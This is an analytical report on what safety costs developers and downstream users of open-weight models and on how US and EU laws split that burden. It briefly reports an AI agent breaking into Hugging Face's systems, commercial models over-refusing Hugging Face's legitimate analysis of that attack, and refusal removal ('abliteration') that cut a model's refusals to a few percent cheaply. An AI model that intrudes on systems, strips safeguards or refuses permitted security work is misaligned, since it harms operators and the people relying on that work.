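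People who use open-weight models do not necessarily pay the developer anything, and Hedlin notes that some open-weight labs have trouble raising money for this reason. These labs have little to spend on filtering or testing to make their models safer, and almost all of that spending comes before the model earns anything.

Some laws exempt open models from certain duties, which lowers the developer's costs but does not pay for any safeguards. Hedlin proposes that the American government instead promise in advance to pay developers whose open-weight models meet criteria for both safety and performance, with tens of billions of dollars in total. Developers would then have a reason to pay for safeguards that their customers do not demand. The government would need to test retrained versions of a model as well as the original, or it could pay for safeguards that an attacker can remove for tens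 of dollars.

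## What companies that build on downloaded models pay for and leave out

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people decide which safety measures to keep. Some are hosts or companies that train the model further for their own business, and many are hobbyists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. Only about 3% had more than 100 downloads. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

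### Who uses these models and why

The best-documented users are large companies. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones.

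Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Until then, Cursor's customers could not look up how anyone had tested the Moonshot model.

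DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. The count excludes smaller experiments. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so this use would not appear in the developers' sales figures. The committees were investigating dependence on China rather than safety measures, and three well-known companies are a poor sample of the small firms that download models.

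Some companies choose downloaded models for reasons other than price. WPIC, a marketing company with several hundred employees in China, trained Qwen and Kimi further on 15 years of its own sales data. Its opinion piece in Yicai Global, *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, complains that the makers of closed American models would have taken part of every efficiency gain. Hugging Face had a more urgent reason in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into parts of its systems. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)*, the company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model on its own servers. Over-refusal by closed models can therefore push even a careful user towards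 a model with fewer outside safeguards.

### What a company inherits and what its own training can weaken

A downloaded model comes with the refusals its maker trained into the weights, but a company that wants classifiers or monitoring has to run them itself or rent them from a host.

Further training can weaken a downloaded model's refusals, even if the company's examples are harmless. One explanation in the research is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, training on customer-service answers that all begin by helping could teach the model to begin that way even when it should refuse.

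Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had adapted and published. Eight relatives of a small Llama model scored an average of 4.9 points worse on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. That average includes the original Llama from before its safety training, which was never meant to refuse much. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6, and a group of Qwen models had no average loss. The Llama relatives lost more general ability (9.5 points) than safety, a loss their makers may have accepted in return for doing one task better.

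The loss of safety can also be temporary. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless material such as school mathematics, and asked them 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before the training. The last version was also usually the best at its task, so a company would probably have picked it anyway.

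A company still has to check its model for safety, and automatic checks can mislead it. Some of the models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and began to answer harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard, the classifier that judged the answers, labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe. A company that looked only at the score might spend a week repairing the model's refusals when the problem was that the model could no longer hold a conversation.

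Han and Takahashi also offer a repair that takes little compute. They compare the safety-trained model's internal activity on different kinds of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, to find a direction associated with safe behaviour. They turn this direction into a small change to the weights that anyone can apply to other models from the same family without training them. On average, it raised the Llama group's safety score by 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. With the Qwen models, gains in safety came with more over-refusal and a greater loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the repair withstands a determined attacker, and they warn that publishing such directions could help people who want to remove refusals.

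### The bill for a small company

Suppose a company with two employees sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. It adapts gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, and rents computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The assistant handles 300,000 requests a month, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 250 of output. The prices for training, serving, storing and classifying come from AWS's August 2026 price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, for its main American regions. All other figures are assumptions, including the traffic, the hours of labour and the labour cost of $75 an hour.

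| Item | Calculation | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 4 versions × 10 hours × $80 | $3,200 |
| Serving the model | $0.09 per million input tokens, $0.39 per million output tokens | $837 |
| Storing the model | $1.95 a month | $23 |
| **Product subtotal** | | **$4,060** |
| Running a classifier | 2,250 tokens read at $0.07 per million, 200 written at $0.20, for each request | $711 |
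| Writing the classifier's policy and checking its mistakes | 24 hours | $1,800 |
| Retesting after each change | 4 versions × 16 hours | $4,800 |
| Storing logs for six months | 2.1 GB a month at $0.03 per GB | under $5 |
| Reading a sample of the logs | 2 hours a week | $7,800 |
| Handling incidents | 16 hours to write a plan, two incidents of 20 hours | $4,200 |
| **Safety subtotal** | | **about $19,300** |

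The safety measures cost almost five times as much as training and running the model, and staff time makes up 96% of the safety cost. The 248 hours total about six weeks of one person's work. If the two employees cost $300,000 a year, safety is about 6% of the company's total costs.

The retesting estimate includes seven hours for reading about 430 answers to harmful questions, at one minute each. With that many questions for each version, the company has roughly an 80% chance of noticing that refusals have fallen from 95% to 90%. The other nine hours are for testing the product itself. Generating the answers costs less than a dollar.

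Most of the bill is fixed. If the company had ten times as many requests and still read logs for two hours a week, its safety costs would rise only to about $25,800, and the cost per request would fall from about 0.5 cents to 0.07 cents. But the company would be reading a much smaller share of its logs and would probably have more incidents.

At this size, a closed model can be cheaper than a downloaded one. On the same price list, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, would cost $2,376 a year for this traffic without further training, compared with $4,060 for the adapted open model. GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger closed model, would cost $23,760. With Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day and the same number of tokens in each, the adapted model would cost about $10,000 a year, Luna $19,000 and Terra $193,000. Price therefore gives a large company more reason than a small one to adapt a model. A small company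 that chooses a closed model also gets safeguards that the provider maintains, although it still has to test its own product.

An owner short of time can save $18,600 a year by skipping everything except the classifier, and will notice no difference until something goes wrong. But the classifier alone may give weak protection. *SafePro (2026)* tested two ready-made classifiers on unsafe instructions for agents doing professional work. The gpt-oss-safeguard model used in the example recognised 50.5% of them and Qwen3Guard 10.9%. General-purpose models acting as judges did much better. Using Luna as the judge would raise the cost of the check from $711 to about $2,700 a year, though SafePro's results are for other models.

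### What hosts switch on by default

Companies that host models can do some of this work for a small company. Microsoft filters the text models it hosts unless the customer opts out. Its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* says the filters block hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm rated medium or worse. By default, Microsoft also checks requests for jailbreaks and answers for protected text and code. None of these categories covers help with hacking.

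The customer can switch off the content filters when it sets up a model or later. Some other programming interfaces also leave the filters out unless the customer adds them separately. Microsoft may charge extra for filtering, and when a filter blocks something, the customer pays for both the check and the model's work.

Amazon's customers have to set up a filter themselves and name it in each request, according to AWS. AWS cut the price of content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units in December 2024, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). A text unit is 1,000 characters. If the small company checked only the shopper's message and the assistant's answer, at one unit each, it would pay $1,080 a year. The same filter would cost about €1,860 in Amazon's European cloud, where the rate is about €0.26 per 1,000 units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock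 pricing*.

These defaults probably matter more than the prices. A two-person company is likely to keep whatever the host has switched on and put off anything that takes an afternoon to set up. But it is unclear how many of Microsoft's customers switch the filters off or how many of Amazon's switch them on, and only the hosts can count them.

### What surveys and model cards reveal about practice

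Surveys give only a rough idea of what downstream companies do. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers (2025)* surveyed product managers about generative AI, and approximately 80% reported at least one "responsible AI practice". Managers could meet that low bar without retesting a model, because the options included "Take ethical / responsible AI trainings", which 42.6% chose, and asking about data or models to understand their limitations, which 38.3% chose. In interviews, managers said they mostly adopted practices they could do alone and with few resources, such as a gut check of a model's answer.

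Small companies seem to do less safety work than large ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, finds that startups struggle more than large technology companies to get support for responsible AI work. In one 2021 study, people at small businesses and startups considered it important to test their models for bias but had little time to do so because of the pressure to survive. Much of this research is about fairness and explanations rather than misuse. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) states that most AI development teams have no dedicated safety expertise, but the study tested models and did not examine the teams themselves.

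Figures for what small companies spend on safety are hard to find, so there is little to compare the $19,300 with. A useful survey would ask companies how many hours they spent on testing after they last changed a model, and whether anyone had read the logs that month. Companies can answer these questions from their records. Asking whether they take safety seriously would be less useful, because nearly all of them would say yes.

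Documentation is easier to study because it is public. On Hugging Face, a "model card" describes a model and, ideally, its risks. Four studies of these cards reached very different results. *RiskRAG* (2025) looked for sections on risks, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked for safety evaluations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for safety-specific fields. Erfan and colleagues used a program that turns each model's public information into standard fields.

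| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RiskRAG* | 450,000 cards, July 2024 | A section on risks | 14% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards for varied models | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | A safety-risk field that software can read | 10% |

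The most popular models do better partly because large companies made many of them. Among those 500, however, models with more downloads did not have more thorough cards. Chae and colleagues also counted generously, since many cards offer only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. The 10% figure may be too low, because a program can miss a warning that a person would find.

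Of the 64,000 risk sections that *RiskRAG* found, only 2,672 were unique, so on average about 24 model cards shared the same text. Copying the original developer's warning is reasonable if the model hasn't changed, but after further training the warning may no longer be accurate.

Labels can also make a model sound less safe than it is. Özcan and colleagues point out that Hugging Face has thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose makers have tried to remove the refusals. The abliterated Llama in Han and Takahashi's sample scored only 1.9 points worse on safety than the ordinary one. Other attempts work far better. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes one that cut refusals in a recent model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Hobbyists can download the modified models for free, and most don't have to worry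 about customers or lawyers.

### Losses to the company and losses to strangers

A company has good reason to pay for safety when it would bear the loss itself. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, went too far when he said of the House report that companies will always ignore security and safety to save money.

Suppose the customer-service assistant wrongly promises refunds that cost the company $6,000 a year, and $2,000 of extra testing would prevent half of them. The tests would save the company $3,000, so it should buy them. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that a criminal uses the assistant to defraud strangers of $200,000, an expected harm of $10,000 a year. Monitoring that costs $2,000 and prevents half of that harm would save the public $5,000. But the victims will probably never find out which model wrote the messages. If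 the company expects to pay only 2% of the damage, monitoring saves it $100, and it will not spend the $2,000.

The maker of a downloaded model has almost the opposite incentives from a company that builds on it. The maker loses nothing when one shop's assistant promises the wrong refund, and may not know the shop exists. But it could face lawsuits, new laws and years of bad publicity if its model helped someone make a weapon. A downstream company may therefore test answers about refunds, medical doses or legal deadlines more thoroughly than any lab does, while spending nothing to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

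This division of work is fine as long as someone covers each risk. Frauds and small hacks are the most likely to go uncovered, because each is too small to embarrass the model's maker and the victims are not customers of the downstream company.

### Who should do what

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes four tests for assigning a duty along the supply chain: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who profits, and who has the skill and money to act. For many risks, all four point to the same party. The model's maker chooses the training data and employs the experts, so it should deal with the model's knowledge of weapons. A hospital knows its patients and can check the model's advice to them, so it should do the clinical testing.

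The tests can give conflicting answers for a downloaded model. Suppose a four-person company trains an open model to give legal advice and the model becomes easier to jailbreak. The company profits from the new version and has sole control of it, but may lack the maker's skill to repair it. Teichmann suggests that a small company like this should document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while the maker fixes fundamental faults. The maker can fix those faults in its next release, but the company benefits only if it installs that release and repeats its training, which in the example takes $800 and 16 hours of testing. For DoorDash, replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

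The maker can also provide information about a model with the least work. If it spends 40 hours describing how it tested the model and which kinds of further training weaken the refusals, and this saves each of 1,000 downstream companies five hours, they save 5,000 hours in total. The maker gets little of that benefit, which may be one reason so many model cards contain little detail. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models a new one was built from. The House committees also recommend a standard for recording a model's origin, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot's role.

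Model makers could try to pass duties on by contract, but Chae and colleagues found a use policy in only 21% of the 500 model cards. More than 60% of the models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Even a valid contract would be hard to enforce, because the maker of an open-weight model usually cannot see who is breaking the terms.

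Teichmann's scheme has roles for companies that make a model, adapt it, build it into products or use it, but no separate role for companies that host it. Hosts deserve one because they can see the traffic of many small companies at once. If a host spent $500,000 a year looking for fraud and hacking across 1,000 customers, each customer would pay $500, far less than the $7,800 that reading logs costs in the example. The host could also recognise a criminal who moves from one customer's assistant to another, which no single customer could do.

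The drawback is privacy, since a company that chose an open model to keep its records to itself may not want a host to read them. Hugging Face chose its own servers partly for that reason. A reasonable compromise would be for hosts to run automatic filters by default and let customers with a good reason, such as security teams, switch them off after verifying their identity. This would not cover companies that own their servers or hobbyists who run models on a good graphics card at home.

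## How laws divide the burden between large and small developers

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, so identical duties for every developer would cost the smallest developers the largest share of their revenue. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU try to avoid this by reserving their strictest duties for developers that use a great deal of training compute. California and New York also consider a developer's revenue.

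### Three laws and their thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. All of them must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The California State Assembly (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of the bill.

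Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's annual outside audits, safety procedures before training, and penalties based on computing cost. SB 53 also sets up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). CalCompute could lower small developers' costs without weakening anyone's duties, although those developers need not spend the savings on safety.

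New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike SB 53, does not protect whistleblowers.

The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk" and gives its maker further duties.

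| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk |
| Revenue | More duties above $500 million | More duties above $500 million | No threshold |
| Main duties at the top level | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Much the same | Testing, reducing risks, incident reports, security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
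| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

How heavy a maximum penalty is depends on the law and the developer's revenue. For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion. For a developer with €20 million in revenue, 3% would be only €600,000, but the EU's maximum is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the developer could be fined up to three-quarters of its revenue. The European Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would probably fine such a developer far less, but the maximum might still worry a cautious investor.

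### Three developers under these laws

The compute thresholds are easier to understand as dollar amounts. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $4 an hour, training with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $28 million. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $280 million. These figures exclude salaries, failed runs and experiments.

The table applies the laws to three invented developers. The frontier lab trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and earns $50 billion a year. The open-weight developer trains with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $300 million and spends $600 million on research. The startup is the two-person company from the earlier example, which adapts a downloaded model for customer service.

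| Developer | Computing for training | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $2.8 billion | All duties | All duties |
| Open-weight developer | $140 million | None | All duties |
| Startup | $3,200 | None | None as a model maker |

The open-weight developer can probably afford the EU's paperwork. The Future Society's higher estimate of the cost, about €1.4 million, would be roughly 0.5% of the developer's revenue. The Act exempts free, open models from some documentation, but not if they pose systemic risk. The developer of such a model has to keep tracking and reducing its risks, but it can't monitor or recall the model after release, so it has to do nearly all of this work beforehand.

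If the same developer used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its next model, it would also have the basic duties in California. But SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the state would have little means of enforcing those duties.

SB 53 counts only the computing a developer uses itself, so the startup does not become a frontier developer by downloading a giant model. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a model maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third would cost about $9 million, nearly 3,000 times what the startup spends on training. The EU Act also has rules for particular uses, such as hiring and lending, that can apply to a company of any size.

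Exempting the maker of a free model can also create work for a startup that builds on it. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its maker does not have to give downstream developers the documentation that the maker of a closed model must provide, so the startup may have to run its own tests to find the model's limits.

### Why compute and revenue miss some models

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can get more ability from the same compute by using better data or algorithms, or by training a small model on a stronger one's answers (distillation). Suppose the compute needed for a certain dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. If it takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would take 5 × 10²⁵ in a year, and a new model trained with that much compute would fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶.

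This matters most for open-weight models, which often come from developers with less computing power. In the British government's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, neither state's thresholds would cover it.

Revenue is a fairly good indicator of whether a company can afford compliance, but a poor indicator of whether its model is dangerous. A lab with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, and an open-weight developer may earn little because it gives its best model away. Under SB 53, either would have only the basic duties even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

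The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes basing frontier rules on features of the company, such as its total annual spending on AI research or computing. This would cover a lab with no product but miss a small team with a cheap, dangerous model, which is one reason to keep some rules for models and their uses as well.

The EU Act partly addresses risky models below its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. But someone has to test a model to learn its abilities. If every developer had to prove its model harmless, the smallest developers would pay the fixed cost that the thresholds are meant to spare them. A regulator could instead test the models it suspects are dangerous, at the taxpayer's expense.

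### The argument over 10²⁵ FLOP

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal mainly for the American federal government. It would cover a developer only if the developer met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

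A developer that met the proposal's revenue and spending conditions would have to publish a safety framework, report on its risks every six months, pay for a security programme and let an independent evaluator examine its models. Penalties would grow with its worldwide revenue. These duties are stricter than SB 53's, but the conditions would exempt most small companies.

Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

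David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's main adviser on AI, criticized the draft on X the next day. He asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" in a post reproduced in part by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued on 30 November that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than rich labs would.

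Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer the frontier. EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. A well-funded startup could pay the $28 million in the example above. His prediction would be plausible if compute were the only condition, because computing tends to get cheaper and more companies would cross the threshold each year.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas. If the bill keeps both conditions, the second would still exempt a startup that earns $50 million and spends $100 million on research, however much computing it uses. Cheaper chips would not make it easier to reach $500 million in revenue, a figure that Anthropic would adjust for inflation. The open-weight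 developer in the table would also be exempt until its research budget passed $1 billion.

Sacks could still reasonably worry that a future official might want to lower the conditions, which a government agency would review at least once a year under the framework. Congress could limit this risk by writing the financial thresholds into the law and requiring a vote to change them.

Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a Chinese business article about the draft, counts only five companies that meet the framework's conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The list looks too short, since Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba also train large models and have huge research budgets, but even if the true number is ten, the framework doesn't cover most of Silicon Valley. Huxiu argues more convincingly that a company that grows past the thresholds has to acquire a safety team, outside evaluations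 and a reporting system all at once.

Other critics found the draft too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Small developers could afford such audits, but the public would learn little from them.

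Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise the part of the bill about state laws. The critics who think the bill covers too many companies and those who think it is too weak for the largest ones could both be right.

### What each man wants instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and that the industry now needs to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

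Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's call for regulation. But Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and their leaders want an AI law, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The White House may resist their efforts.

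According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers liability to a system of government approval because he thinks the prospect of paying for defective products should keep developers careful. The EU's new rules on strict product liability start on 9 December 2026.

Liability suits small developers in one respect, because a company whose product harms nobody pays little beyond insurance and legal advice. Liability works less well for rare disasters. If a startup has $2 million in the bank and its model causes $1 billion in damage, the startup can lose only the $2 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest of the damage. Victims also have to identify the model involved, which is especially difficult with downloaded models. Compulsory insurance would help when a developer can't pay for the damage, but insurers would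 want evidence that the model was safe, and developers would pay for some of that testing through their premiums.

### Do large labs gain from safety rules?

Sacks has accused Amodei of "regulatory capture". As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, and so gets rid of startups and open-source rivals. Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", an agency like the American offices that license drivers. He predicts that it would create long queues for approval and put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

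Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. This timing is a reason to examine the labs' proposals closely, but it is weak evidence of their motives, because more capable open-weight models increase both the competition and the possible danger. An honest lab and a cynical one might therefore start warning at the same time.

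Amodei answered the charge in a post on X in August, writing that Anthropic designs its proposals to hold back the frontier labs "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited exemptions in California's bills, stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and the idea of controlling how fast the best models advance while those behind them catch up.

Amodei overstated one of these examples by saying that SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. Such a company still has the basic duties if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Few small companies can afford to do that, so the mistake hardly affects his argument.

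Whether a safety law would benefit Anthropic depends on what the law requires. A limit on how fast the best models can advance would hurt the leaders. If an open-weight developer is six months behind and the leading lab has to wait three months, the gap halves. A requirement to write safety frameworks and model reports has nearly the opposite effect. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the law would formalise what it and many other frontier labs already did. Such a law costs those labs little, but a newcomer that crosses the threshold would have to pay for all of this work.

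Some of the framework's other provisions would help closed labs in particular. The framework would create channels for them to tell the government and each other about attempts to distil their models. This could prevent a rival from copying dangerous abilities, but it could also protect the labs' prices from cheap imitations. In extreme cases, the government could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A closed lab could obey within hours, but an open-weight developer could not, and an exemption for small companies would not help it once it was large.

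In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos sees support for both sides of the argument over stricter rules in the break-in at Hugging Face. The attacker was an AI agent, which supports stricter rules, but the company used an open-weight model to investigate, and it would have lost that tool if a rule had driven such models off the market.

Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less useful for predicting how many AI developers would survive, because restaurants mostly compete within a city while one model can serve the whole world. Amodei argues that the need for computing power concentrates the AI industry whatever the law requires.

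### Changes that open-source developers won

Open-source developers have had some success changing California's bills, although the clearest example concerns children's ages. A 2025 law, AB 1043, required companies that provide operating systems to ask users their age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, a free operating system, may have no accounts to add the question to.

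Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how developers and open-source organisations explained this to legislators. A revised bill, AB 1856, excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. It also made clear that the duties did not apply to people who only contribute components. Colorado took a similar approach.

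Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 dropped this requirement. It is hard to know how much open-source developers influenced the change, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047 and legislators removed several other strict provisions at the same time.

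Slater opposes a blanket exemption for open projects and thinks a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. An open-weight AI developer would then have to test its model before release, but would not have to monitor people who run it on their own computers. An exemption based only on the licence, like the one for operating systems, would be riskier for AI, because a company with billions of dollars could escape every duty by publishing its most dangerous model. The EU Act avoids this by denying its open-source exemption to models that pose systemic risk.

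Such changes also require lawyers and engineers with time to follow legislation, and Slater sees a shortage of both. A large lab can employ a team in Washington, while a small project may learn about a bill only after it has become law. Influencing a law is therefore another fixed cost that favours large developers.

### Open weights in return for an antitrust exemption

A "safe harbour" legally protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. American labs want one from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats and on Chinese attempts to distil their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring labs that use the safe harbour to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version has passed an independent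 risk evaluation.

The proposal would apply safety rules to everyone but make the labs pay for the evaluations. It would also give downstream developers models they could plan around. Several hosts could then offer the same model and compete on price. The startup in the table might get a cheaper and better-tested model than the one it uses now.

The labs would have to decide whether an antitrust exemption allowing them to cooperate was worth the business they might lose to their own free models. An independent American developer of open-weight models could also suffer, because it would have to compete with free models from much richer companies and might have little use for the exemption. If the evaluations were lax, the schedule would also pressure everyone to publish a model that nobody could withdraw.

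### SB 53 after its first months

The most detailed review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks what they say. They call the law a critical first step. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

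Their summary describes several basic questions as unresolved, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a safety framework must be. Both affect the cost. A five-page framework and a 200-page one might each satisfy the same sentence in the law, but the second takes far more staff time. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

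The report's summary is about making the law work and gives no figures for what companies have spent on it. The direct burden on small developers is probably close to zero, because a company has no duties until it uses about $280 million worth of computing, at the prices assumed above. The best evidence that the added burden on frontier labs is small is Anthropic's statement that they already did most of what SB 53 requires. But Anthropic supported the bill and made the statement before the law took effect.

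The heavier burdens described in this debate are predictions. New York's law has not taken effect, Anthropic's bill is a draft, and neither Sacks nor Huxiu has measured what compliance would cost a startup. California could collect some evidence by asking each company how many hours it spent on its framework and reports, and how many of those hours it would have spent anyway. The state could also look for developers that stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP or $500 million in revenue, which would suggest that they consider the duties above those thresholds expensive.

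## What developers' decisions show about the costs they accept

The costs a developer will accept are easiest to judge when a safety measure becomes expensive and the developer has to keep, change or drop it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced several such choices in 2026. Their decisions involved real customers and money, so they are better evidence than a laboratory game, but most had more than one possible cause. For example, a company may have held a model back for safety, or the model may already have been behind schedule.

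### The promise to pause

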